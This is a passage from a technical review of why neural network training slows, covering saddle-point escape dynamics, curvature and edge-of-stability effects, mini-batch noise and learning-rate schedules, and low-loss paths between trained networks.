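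Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, found the same pattern in ReLU networks. Near the origin, doubling all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by 2ᴸ. The researchers call a direction in which the loss falls steadily an escape direction. Weights that point in an escape direction keep that direction and only grow. With two layers, they grow exponentially. With more layers, the waiting time is proportional to 1/‖w‖ᴸ⁻², where ‖w‖ is the length of the starting weight vector.

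They also found that during the fastest escape, each weight matrix in the later layers is close to rank one, meaning that it passes on mostly a single pattern, and the ReLUs in those layers have almost no effect. The first layers can be more complex. For a small dataset that they constructed, the first matrix has rank two. They suggest that training then moves to further saddles of increasing rank, but their proofs cover only the first escape.

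### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Saddles away from the origin arise because a wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that every critical point of a narrow network with one hidden layer reappears in wider networks.

Suppose that the narrow network has smooth units and is at a critical point. We can widen it by adding a copy of one hidden unit with the same incoming weights and splitting the original outgoing weight v, so that the copy gets γv and the original keeps (1 − γ)v. The network's outputs stay the same. The gradient for an outgoing weight depends only on the unit's activity and the network's errors, which have not changed, so it is zero for both units. The gradients for the two sets of incoming weights are γ and 1 − γ times the old gradient, so they are also zero. The wider network is therefore at a critical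 point for every value of γ. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero also gives a critical point, provided that such a unit outputs zero.

In the absolute-value example, adding a unit can turn the global minimum of a narrow network into a saddle point of a wider one. A single ReLU unit can fit only one of the two inputs, say 1 and not −1, so its lowest loss is 1/4. Adding a second unit with both weights at zero leaves the loss at 1/4, and all the slopes of the loss are zero there. If the new unit's incoming weight becomes −t and its outgoing weight t, the loss falls to (1 − t²)²/4, but if both become −t, it rises to (1 + t²)²/4.

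This example also produces a plateau in training. Suppose the first unit starts with weights of 0.01, and the second with an incoming weight of −0.0001 and an outgoing weight of 0.0001. The first unit then takes about 9 time units to grow and the second about 18. Between those times, the loss stays near 1/4.

Under mild conditions, minima where a narrow network does not fit the data turn into saddles in this way. Zimmermann and colleagues' students showed an exception, in which splitting one particular ReLU unit left the wider network at a poor local minimum. Copying a ReLU unit can even destroy a critical point. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) traces this to the kink in the ReLU, where the loss can slope upwards on both sides. If γ is negative for one of the copies, its slopes turn downwards, so the loss can fall immediately.

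### Why training visits the saddles in order

The existence of these saddles does not explain why training would go near them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) addresses this for any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units. These can be hidden units, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that a network applies at every position of an image). The paper extends Fukumizu and Amari's construction to all three.

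Their explanation starts from symmetry. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. In the networks they analyse, a unit with zero weights also stays at zero. In both cases, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. Random starting weights never match exactly, but a run that starts close to such a configuration can stay close to it for a long time. The run first approaches a solution that needs only one unit, and slows down because this solution is a saddle point. Then a second unit starts to contribute, and the process repeats until the network fits the data.

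The network thus learns simple solutions before more complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. What counts as simple depends on the architecture. As training proceeds, linear networks learn solutions of increasing rank, ReLU networks add kinks, convolutional networks add kernels and attention layers add heads. This bias does not by itself imply that simpler solutions do better on new data.

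For this to happen, one part of the network has to grow well before the rest. Zhang and colleagues found two ways in which it can:

- In linear networks, the data cause the separation. A mode of strength s at first grows like eˢᵗ. If two modes with strengths 2 and 1 both start at 0.0001, the weaker one is only at 0.01 when the stronger reaches 1. All units grow along the stronger mode together, so the weight matrices have low rank.
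- In attention without the softmax, the starting weights cause it. Each head's growth resembles dv/dt = v², which favours whichever head is ahead. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.005, the second has merely doubled by the time the first reaches 1. The result is sparse weights, with a few large heads and the rest near zero.

Zhang and colleagues used simulations to check the different predictions of the two mechanisms. When they made all modes equally strong, the linear network kept only its first plateau, while the attention model still had several. Adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus, because the largest starting values were then closer together, but adding hidden units to the linear network changed little.

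They derived these dynamics only for two-layer networks in which each unit's output is linear or quadratic in its incoming weights. Some deeper networks also moved from saddle to saddle in their simulations, but they have no general theory of when this happens. Tanh networks probably do not move this way in general. Their weights become nearly rank one early in training, as in a linear network, but this does not make a tanh network equivalent to a narrower one.

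Wu and colleagues tracked a complete training run of a ReLU network with 50 hidden units, five training examples and starting weights of around 0.000005. Training went through three plateaus. The first two ended after about 42,000 and 152,000 steps, each time because a group of units with tiny weights began to grow. By the third plateau, the only units that still had tiny weights were inactive on all five examples, and the network had reached a local minimum.

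Wu and colleagues prove that such a network with one output, if its starting weights are small enough, can leave a saddle only by enlarging units that are still tiny but active on at least one example. Once no such units remain, any critical point the network approaches is a local minimum. Saddles and local minima can therefore both help explain this run, which saddles delayed before it ended at a local minimum.

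Leaving a saddle can also make a network worse on new data. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a minimal network trained on 100 examples for two million steps. The run stalled on a plateau, moved slowly past a nearly optimal solution, and finally reached one that overfitted the data. With noisy data, the training loss was flat near the good solution as well as on the plateau, so the loss curve alone would not have shown that the good solution was the better place to stop.

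### An escape law for non-linear networks

How long a deep non-linear network stays near the origin was unclear until recently. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived a law for the first escape. Suppose that the first r layers start with weights of relative size ε, while all later layers start at ordinary size. For small ε, the escape time is then proportional to

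- 1/Γ if r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
- 1/(Γεʳ⁻²) if r is 3 or more

The total number of layers affects only the constant factor in the delay. If seven weights in a chain of ten start at 1 and three start at 0.01, the product of the seven stays close to 1 during the first escape. The other three therefore grow at a rate of about u², as in the three-weight chain, so the delay is about 100 time units. If all ten started at 0.01, the delay would be more than a quadrillion time units.

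Γ measures how strongly the inputs linearly predict the desired output. It is the length of the vector whose entries are the average of each input times the desired output. If the desired output consists of several features that partly cancel in these averages, Γ is small and the plateau is long. In one comparison, predictions of the escape time based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while those based on measures that ignored the cancellation were off by 38% or more.

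The proof reduces the whole network to one growing number. In linear and ReLU networks, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps the difference between the sums of squared weights of neighbouring layers constant, so layers that start at a similar size grow together. With smooth units φ, this difference can drift, at a rate that depends on

zφ′(z) − φ(z)

where z is the input to a unit. For tanh, this is about −2z³/3. At z = 0.01 it is less than a millionth, so the small layers still grow almost in step until the network has left the saddle.

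The law assumes a fully connected network with a single output, squared-error loss and infinitely small training steps. The units must be smooth, return zero for a zero input and have a positive slope there, conditions that tanh meets but ReLU does not. The inputs must average zero and not take extreme values too often. The network's tiny initial output must also be at least slightly aligned with the target.

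Finally, Γ must not be zero. XOR fails this condition when its inputs and outputs are coded as −1 and 1, because neither input is correlated with the desired output. The law then does not apply, and any escape happens on a different timescale.

Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on networks with two to five small layers, trained on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each number of small layers, they set the constant from one MNIST measurement. The law then closely predicted the escape times for other starting sizes and for CIFAR-10. The predictions also held with ordinary gradient descent and SGD.

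A network with a single output leaves the origin only once. Even if the target has several features, they all begin to grow together rather than in stages, because the correlations between the inputs and one output form a single vector, which has only one mode. Saxe and colleagues' stages require several outputs, whose correlations with the inputs form a matrix with several modes. Later stages may still occur in single-output networks, as they did in Wu and colleagues' run, but the law covers only the first escape.

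### General theorems about strict saddles

Other results apply to smooth functions in general, not only to neural networks, but they concern strict saddles. Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent almost never ends at a strict saddle. A year later, Simon Du and colleagues showed that it can still take exponentially long to get past a series of them.

While a run is slowed near one saddle, its displacement along the direction that leads away from the next saddle can shrink, which makes the next delay longer. If each delay were twice as long as the one before, the thirtieth would be about 500 million times as long as the first.

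Chi Jin and colleagues proved in 2017 that small random changes to the weights solve this problem. Such a change restores some displacement in the downhill direction, and negative curvature then makes that displacement grow exponentially. The number of steps required hardly depends on the number of weights. Mini-batch gradient noise can have the same effect if enough of it lies in the direction of negative curvature.

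Degenerate saddles fall outside these theorems, as Rawal and DeWeese point out for the origin of deep networks. Lee and colleagues' proof relies on a negative eigenvalue, which pushes almost all nearby runs away. Without one, runs can end at the saddle. For example, the function x³ has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0. With a small step size, every run that starts slightly to the right of zero moves towards zero and never passes it, although the function keeps falling on the left. A run from a random start therefore has a real chance of ending there.

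In the three-weight network with loss (1 − abc)²/2, almost no run ends at the origin, but for a different reason. With infinitely small steps, a² − b² and b² − c² stay constant, so a run can end there only if its weights all start at exactly the same distance from zero. This argument relies on the network's structure and doesn't limit how long the origin can delay a run.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee has a similar gap. It ensures only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small and no curvature is strongly negative, and a degenerate saddle already meets both conditions. With all three weights at 0.01, the most negative curvature is only −0.02, compared with about −1 in the two-weight network, and it is zero at the saddle itself. Noise can still help in practice. A perturbation that raised all three weights to 0.1 would cut the remaining wait from about 99 time units to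 9, but the benefit depends on the perturbation's size and direction.

### When the starting weights are not small

Most of these long delays depend on small starting weights, but standard methods of choosing them make each weight small without making the layer's overall effect small. A common choice is to draw each weight at random with a variance of about 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. With 1,000 inputs, a typical weight is about 0.03, but each unit adds up 1,000 weighted inputs, so a signal keeps roughly its size as it passes through the layer. Rawal and DeWeese create small layers by multiplying weights of ordinary size by ε. A network that uses the standard weights unchanged has no small layers, so the law gives no reason to expect a long first plateau.

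In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, larger starting weights made the plateaus shorter. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but without pronounced pauses. Large random weights are almost certainly far from any setting where the network acts like a narrower one, so training generally does not pass close to the saddles. Bantzis and colleagues describe the extreme case, called the lazy regime, in which a very wide network can fit the data by changing its weights only slightly. The loss is then almost convex in the region that training crosses.

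The rank of the starting weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small random disturbance. The loss dropped immediately because the network was not near a saddle, but plateaus appeared later, when the network needed modes that the starting weights lacked.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* shows that well-chosen starting weights can keep the delay from growing with depth in linear networks. Random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, do this, and so can layer-by-layer pretraining under certain conditions on the data. Deep linear networks have no poor local minima, so this result offers an explanation for the success of pretraining in the 2000s that does not involve such minima.

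The theory is therefore a well-supported explanation for plateaus in networks that start near the origin or near a narrower network. Researchers have also seen plateaus in transformers, but a plateau in a network with ordinary starting weights could have other causes, such as uneven curvature, which slows gradient descent even on a convex loss function.

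## The view that uneven curvature and gradient noise are the obstacle

The third explanation of slow training is that uneven curvature slows gradient descent and noisy mini-batch gradients can slow it further. Uneven curvature has this effect even on a convex function, which has no saddles or poor local minima. Momentum, per-weight step sizes and a falling learning rate help with these problems, and people use these methods to train networks in practice.

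### A narrow bowl can take as long as a saddle

The bowl (100x² + 0.01y²)/2 from earlier has a condition number κ of 10,000. With a step size of 1 divided by the sharpness, half the stability limit, each step multiplies the error along the flattest direction by 1 − 1/κ. The number of steps the error needs to fall tenfold is

ln 10 / −ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 23,000

In the earlier comparison, a saddle with equally weak negative curvature took just as long to leave. Better settings speed up both cases:

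| Method | Steps for the error in the bowl to fall tenfold | Steps for the displacement from the saddle to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 1/sharpness | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Best fixed step for the bowl | 11,500 | 11,500 |
| Best momentum settings for the bowl | about 115 | about 280 |

Momentum helps so much because it makes the number of steps grow with the square root of the condition number κ instead of with κ itself. But it also speeds up escape from saddle points, so its success in practice is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

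The loss curve doesn't distinguish a bowl from a saddle either while the plateau lasts. At the same distance from the critical point, one step lowers the loss by almost exactly the same amount in both. The curves differ noticeably only later, when progress slows further in the bowl and speeds up at the saddle. With exact gradients and a fixed, stable step size, the loss in a bowl never starts to fall faster, so a sudden drop after a plateau would point to something other than a bowl. But ordinary training has noisy gradients and changing step sizes, which can also cause such drops.

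### When separate step sizes help

Adam gives each weight its own step size, which can remove some kinds of uneven curvature but not others. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) compares two bowls with the same pair of curvatures, say 10,000 and 1. In the first bowl, the steep direction changes only the first weight, so dividing each weight's step by that weight's curvature reduces the condition number to 1. In the second, the steep direction changes both weights equally. Each weight's curvature is then about 5,000, so the same division shortens both steps equally and the condition number stays at 10,000.

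Podorozhny also measured curvature in networks trained with exact gradients to reproduce a single image. Where Adam stalled, the largest eigenvalue was 100,000 to a million times the size of the lowest one, even after allowing for Adam's rescaling. Momentum could at best reduce the dependence on this ratio to its square root, which is still 300 to 1,000. But the lowest eigenvalue can be negative, so a large ratio does not by itself indicate a narrow bowl. Podorozhny therefore split the gradient into parts along steep, nearly flat and downward-bending directions. Podorozhny treats a persistent flat part, together with many downward-bending directions, as a sign of a stall near a saddle. One of the image-fitting designs stalled in this way, so uneven curvature and saddles can hold up the same run.

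### Straight lines from start to finish

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, looked for obstacles with a very simple test. They took the weights before training, w₀, and after training, w₁, and computed the loss at points on the straight line between them:

w(α) = (1 − α)w₀ + αw₁, with α from 0 to 1

They did this for seven models, including fully connected networks with different kinds of units, a convolutional network, a deep linear network and an LSTM trained on English text. In most of them, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line, and its curve was roughly convex. Sampling the line more finely did not reveal any small bumps.

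Three networks were exceptions. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 had a low barrier close to its starting weights. A generative model had a second, high-loss minimum on the line, but SGD's path did not go near it. In the third network, the line was smooth, but a low, steep wall confined SGD to a narrow canyon away from the line. Goodfellow and colleagues found no sign that local minima or saddles had slowed SGD, so they suggested that the main difficulties were "poor conditioning and variance in the gradient estimate".

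They acknowledged that SGD does not follow the straight line. All seven models performed well, so they cautioned that the results may mean only that SGD works well when it meets no obstacles. They also noted that they had measured the loss on the whole training set, whereas SGD uses one mini-batch at a time.

Training can be delayed at a saddle even if the loss falls steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. In the three-weight network from earlier, the loss at (t, t, t) is (1 − t³)²/2, which falls all the way from (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1, 1). Yet gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs about 1,000 steps to get away from the saddle near the start. Goodfellow and colleagues' case against saddles therefore depends on their plots of the loss surface around SGD's actual path. Most of these plots showed negative curvature early on, but SGD did not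 seem to have trouble getting past it.

Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with larger networks and measured the test loss. The earlier result held on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the loss stayed close to its starting value along most of the line, and for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it fell only at the very end. In these two cases, a method that follows the slope would have gained little from knowing the right direction.

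Frankle also drew lines to the final weights from points partway through training. Barriers appeared on these lines after only about 16 of 62,560 steps on CIFAR-10 and about 256 of 112,590 on ImageNet, then disappeared later in training. These results may mean that starting weights perform so badly that almost any line from them leads downhill.

But barriers on the line don't show that training is difficult. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, the starting weights and the training settings of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. With a moderate penalty on large weights, the loss fell steadily along the line. A stronger penalty produced a long plateau on the line, but also the best test accuracy. Some runs without a penalty had a barrier, and when they restarted training from its top, the network trained faster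 and reached a higher accuracy. They concluded that the shape of the line is not a reliable guide to test accuracy. Since they judged success mainly by accuracy on new data, their results are weaker evidence of how hard it was to lower the training loss. Still, a run can go around a barrier, and it can be slow without meeting one, so the straight-line test is weak evidence for any of the three explanations.

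### What measured Hessians look like

Curvature measurements are more direct evidence. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, which is too large to store, but multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing two gradients. Researchers can repeat such products from random starting vectors to estimate how the eigenvalues are distributed without computing each one.

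Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used this method to follow image networks through training. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within the first 1% of steps. After that, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, and some networks had a few outliers far larger than the rest. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports the same pattern for a network with 28 million weights. Earlier researchers had found roughly as many outliers as classes in small classifiers.

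The outliers seem to come from the part of the curvature that a convex problem would also have. In the earlier recurrent and transformer examples, the curvature was the sum of two terms, one from the convex error measure and one from the curvature of the network's outputs. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* traces the outliers to the first term and most of the bulk to the second.

Ghorbani and colleagues identify two ways outlier eigenvalues slow training. First, the outliers force a smaller step size, which slows progress along the flat directions. The flat directions still matter, because in one trained network the near-zero eigenvalues made up almost half of the total curvature. Second, the outliers dominate the mini-batch gradients. Nearly all of the gradient's squared length lay along the ten steepest directions, so the gradient was almost perpendicular to the line leading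 to the final weights, and most of each step moved the weights back and forth across the valley.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread in the current mini-batch. Networks that used it trained faster and had much weaker outliers. If outliers slow training, bringing them back should slow it again. When the mean and spread were computed from the whole training set instead, the outliers returned and training became much slower, although the largest eigenvalue hardly changed. Training speed apparently depended on how far that eigenvalue stood out from the rest. The change could also have affected training in other ways, so the experiment supports the explanation but does not establish that the outliers caused the slowdown.

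Not every network has a loss surface that is mostly flat with a few steep walls. In one network at the end of training on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues summed to 0.434 in absolute value and the positive ones to 0.449. *HessFormer* (2025) reports large negative outliers in a language model with 70 billion weights, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports more striking ones in a model with 120 billion. Both estimates used only about ten Hessian products and standard text collections that may differ from the models' training data, so they may not describe the surface on which these models were trained. But they leave open the possibility that strong negative curvature persists in very large networks.

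### Training at the edge of stability

The step size has to adapt to the curvature, but the curvature also adapts to the step size, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks with full gradients and a fixed step size η. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening. Once it passed 2/η, the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of highest curvature, and the swings grew until the loss went up.

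In a bowl with fixed curvature, the swings would grow forever, but in the networks the sharpness dropped again and training continued. The sharpness then hovered at or just above 2/η, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. They observed it in many small image networks and in a transformer trained on text. With heavy ball momentum, the limit rises from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness rose to that higher value.

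Avoiding this regime would take far more training steps. In one standard network for CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when training followed the slope in almost infinitely small steps. To stay stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the sharpness limit is 12.5, it finished in 329 steps. The condition number therefore depends on the step size as well as the task, because a larger step size keeps training in parts of the surface where the sharpness is lower.

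When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through a run, the sharpness started rising again towards the new limit. Ghorbani and colleagues had instead seen the large eigenvalues shrink after a cut. But they trained their network on mini-batches, and the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value in mini-batch training. Cross-entropy may also have contributed, because its curvature falls as a network's correct predictions become more confident. The 2/η rule therefore predicts the sharpness accurately only for full-gradient training, although large steps and small mini-batches both tend to lead SGD to less sharp regions.

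### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the recovery by looking at how the curvature itself changes from place to place. Suppose that the weights are swinging around a point w̄ along the steepest direction u, and that x is their current distance from it. If S is the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

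The middle term causes the swinging. It changes sign with x, so it cancels out over time. The last term does not cancel, because x² is never negative. It points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. Gradient descent steps against it, so every swing also moves the weights towards lower sharpness.

The two-weight network shows this exactly. If the error is r = 1 − ab, one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², whereas infinitely small steps would leave it unchanged. Close to the curve of minima, the sharpness falls as this difference shrinks. With a step size of 0.021, the sharpness limit is about 95, but the minimum at (10, 0.1) has a sharpness of 100. A run that starts at (10, 0.101) swings further and further from the curve until the swings have made a² − b² small enough, and then settles at a flatter minimum.

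Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a description of the whole path. They average out the swings and ask how large these must be to hold the sharpness at 2/η. If only one direction is unstable, the average of x² has to be

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how quickly ordinary descent would raise the sharpness. The averaged path, or central flow, follows the gradient but leaves out the part that would push the sharpness over the limit. The loss never rises along this path, but it falls more slowly than it would at the same step size without the limit.

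In tests on six kinds of network, including an LSTM and a transformer, the central flow generally stayed close to the path that gradient descent took. The derivation is not a proof, and it does not cover mini-batches or momentum. The flow also takes too much computation to use on large networks, and it becomes less accurate with large step sizes or ReLU units.

Central flows also explain why a smaller step size can lower the loss even without noise. The weights swing between the walls of a valley, while their average stays near the floor. The curvature along the unstable direction is 2/η, so swings with variance σ² add ½ · (2/η) · σ², or σ²/η, to the average loss. Reducing the step size damps the swings and brings the weights closer to the floor, and averaging the weights over time has a similar effect. Research on transformers also uses the picture of a valley with a slowly descending floor.

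The swings also help training. For RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, Cohen and colleagues computed a version of the flow in which the swings no longer lowered the curvature. This version moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and its loss fell more slowly. An optimiser can therefore make up for uneven curvature partly by moving away from the sharpest regions.

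### Mini-batch noise and the falling learning rate

Mini-batch noise adds to the loss in a similar way, even when every direction is stable. Suppose that the mini-batch gradient along a direction of curvature λ has variance σ² around its true value (a different σ² from the size of the swings above). Each step shrinks the displacement but also adds fresh noise with variance η²σ². When the two balance, the noise raises the average loss by

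ησ² / (2(2 − ηλ)) ≈ ησ²/4

The approximation holds when ηλ is small. SGD with a constant step size therefore stops improving at a level above the minimum, and that level is roughly proportional to the step size.

In the earlier example with two training examples and desired outputs of 0.8 and 1.2, the variance of the gradient at (1, 1) is 0.08 along the direction in which SGD jitters. A step size of 0.1 keeps the average loss about 0.002 above the minimum, and a step size of 0.01 keeps it about 0.0002 above. If the surface also had a direction with a curvature of only 0.0002, the error along it would take over a million steps to fall tenfold with the smaller step size, compared with 115,000 with the larger one. Taking large steps first and small ones at the end is therefore faster than taking small steps from the start.

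*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a simulated narrow bowl and artificial noise. A constant learning rate left an average loss of 0.2142 over the last 50 steps, compared with 0.0025 for a rate that dropped in stages. With exact gradients, the schedule was unnecessary. However, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) points out that lowering the rate shrinks all further progress along with the noise.

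For real networks, *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) gives a formula, which it credits to Qiu and colleagues, for how much the loss falls when the learning rate drops to zero. For plain SGD, the drop is

(η/4B) × total variance of the gradient

where B is the number of examples in a mini-batch and the variance is that of single examples, added up over all weights. This is the result for the bowl, summed over every direction. By this estimate, doubling the mini-batch halves the drop, because there was only half as much noise to remove.

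Many large training runs take advantage of this. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly at the start, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. According to *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), the constant stretch can last for up to 80% of training. The loss may look almost flat during this stretch and then drop quickly once the rate comes down. The network was already making progress along the flat directions before the drop, but noise hid part of it, so someone who saw only the curve might mistake the drop for an escape from a saddle.

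*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) compares such schedules with theoretical bounds for convex functions. The bounds predicted how the loss of large models would respond to different schedules, including the benefit of lowering the rate at the end and how long that phase should last. Schedules designed using the bounds also improved training. This is good evidence that much of what happens in large training runs does not depend on saddles or poor local minima. It does not show that the surfaces are convex, since the paper suggests that the match may come from gradients that never shrink to zero because of noise or kinks in the loss. The bounds also do not explain plateaus that start near a known saddle, as in networks with very small starting weights.

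## Do trained networks end in poor local minima?

Poor local minima exist for almost any realistic training set, but ordinary training may not end at them. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from theorems about very wide networks and from low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Most of the evidence that training sometimes ends at poor minima involves unusual starting weights and small networks.

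### Fast convergence without convexity

In an over-parameterised network, the loss is usually non-convex even close to a global minimum. On the two-weight surface, the point (1.01, 1.01) lies just off the curve of global minima, yet the Hessian there has an eigenvalue of −0.02, because the curve bends. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that this is typical when a network has more weights than training examples to fit. They rely on a different property, a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. For a loss that cannot fall below zero, it requires that

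½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w)

throughout some region, for a fixed positive μ. The slope then cannot vanish while the loss is above zero, so the region contains no saddles and no poor local minima.

The inequality also makes gradient descent fast. If no curvature in the region exceeds 1/η, then:

1. Each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L(wₖ)‖².
2. By the inequality, this is at least ημL(wₖ).
3. So L(wₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ημ)L(wₖ), and after k steps the loss is at most (1 − ημ)ᵏ times its starting value.

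On the two-weight surface, ½‖∇L‖² equals (a² + b²)L, so the inequality fails only around the saddle at the origin. A run from (0.5, 0.5) starts with a² + b² = 0.5, and this sum grows during the run, so with a step size of 0.1 the loss falls by at least 5% per step. From (0.01, 0.01), the guaranteed fall on the first step is only 0.002%.

With many training examples, μ comes from the tangent kernel K, a matrix with one row and one column per example. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs on the two corresponding examples. If e is the list of errors and L is half the sum of their squares, then ½‖∇L‖² = ½eᵀKe, which is at least L times the smallest eigenvalue of K.

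If that eigenvalue is zero, some pattern of errors has no effect on the gradient. This happens at the poor minimum described earlier, where two ReLU units that are active on every example predict 2/3 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. At that minimum, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is a straight-line function of the input. The errors are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which average zero and have no upward or downward trend, so no small change to the weights can reduce them. A network with fewer weights than examples always has some pattern of errors that doesn't affect the gradient, but its actual errors need not match that pattern.

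### Why very wide networks reach zero training loss

Liu and colleagues' proof for wide networks has two parts. First, at random starting weights of a suitable size, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is very likely to be positive if the training data are not degenerate. Second, the kernel hardly changes within a fixed distance of those weights, because the second derivatives of the network's output there shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the width.

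Because the loss falls geometrically, gradient descent moves the weights only a limited distance. A wide enough network fits the data before its weights leave the region where the inequality holds, and each weight moves very little, which is called the lazy regime. The loss surface may have many poor minima outside that region, but gradient descent does not reach them.

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Simon Du and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent from random weights brings the training loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer to zero at a geometric rate, if the network's width is a large enough polynomial in the number of examples. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song proved a similar result for recurrent networks in *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), but the width they require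 also grows with sequence length. Their result is compatible with the 50-step recurrence that needed more than 200 trillion steps, because that network had only one state unit.

Liu and colleagues also cover SGD. If the network can fit every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so the mini-batch noise shrinks to zero as training approaches it. SGD can then converge geometrically with a fixed step size, without the noise floor that appears when the network can't fit all the examples at once.

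The widths in these theorems are far larger than those of real networks. According to Sun and colleagues, they typically grow at least with the square of the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that means 2.5 billion units per layer before any constant factors, whereas real layers have hundreds or thousands. *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a later result that needs only linear growth, but for infinitely deep networks. Liu and colleagues' bound is also linear in the number of examples, but it contains a high power of 1/μ. With three hidden layers, halving μ multiplies the required width by about a million.

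There is also evidence that practical networks do not train the way the proofs assume. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which networks behaved differently from their linear approximations. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) found that the tangent kernels of practical networks did not follow the theory's predictions. The theorems therefore show how a non-convex surface can be harmless along the path of training, but not that this is why ordinary networks train well.

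Many large models have too much training data to fit exactly. For these, Liu and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which requires the inequality to hold only while the loss is above some threshold. Gradient descent then reaches the threshold quickly, but below it the loss surface may have any shape, including local minima. They conjecture that many large systems satisfy this condition until training stops.

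### Low-loss paths between trained networks

In 2018, two groups searched for paths between independently trained networks along which the loss stays low, and found them. Researchers call this mode connectivity. If training often ended in separate valleys, one would expect the loss to rise along any path between two such networks.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained ten networks of each design on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. To connect two networks, they placed a chain of intermediate weight settings on the straight line between them. They then moved each setting downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it could not slide towards either end. They kept the settings evenly spaced and added new ones where the loss between neighbours was too high. Finding one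 path took about as much computation as training one network.

The method can settle on a path that is higher than necessary. Draxler and colleagues replaced bad paths with detours through other trained networks, since a path from A to C by way of B is only as high as the higher of its two parts. These are some of the average training losses they found:

| Network and dataset | At the trained networks | Highest point on the path | Untrained network |
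|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 4.6 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 4.6 |

The connected networks were not copies of each other. For ResNets and DenseNets, which are deep image networks with skip connections, at most 70% of the test images that two networks misclassified were the same.

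Timur Garipov and colleagues found such paths independently with a simpler method, which Sun and colleagues describe. They joined two trained settings w₁ and w₂ by the curve

w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²w₂, with t from 0 to 1

and trained only the bend point ψ. Each step of SGD picked a random t and lowered the loss at that point on the curve.

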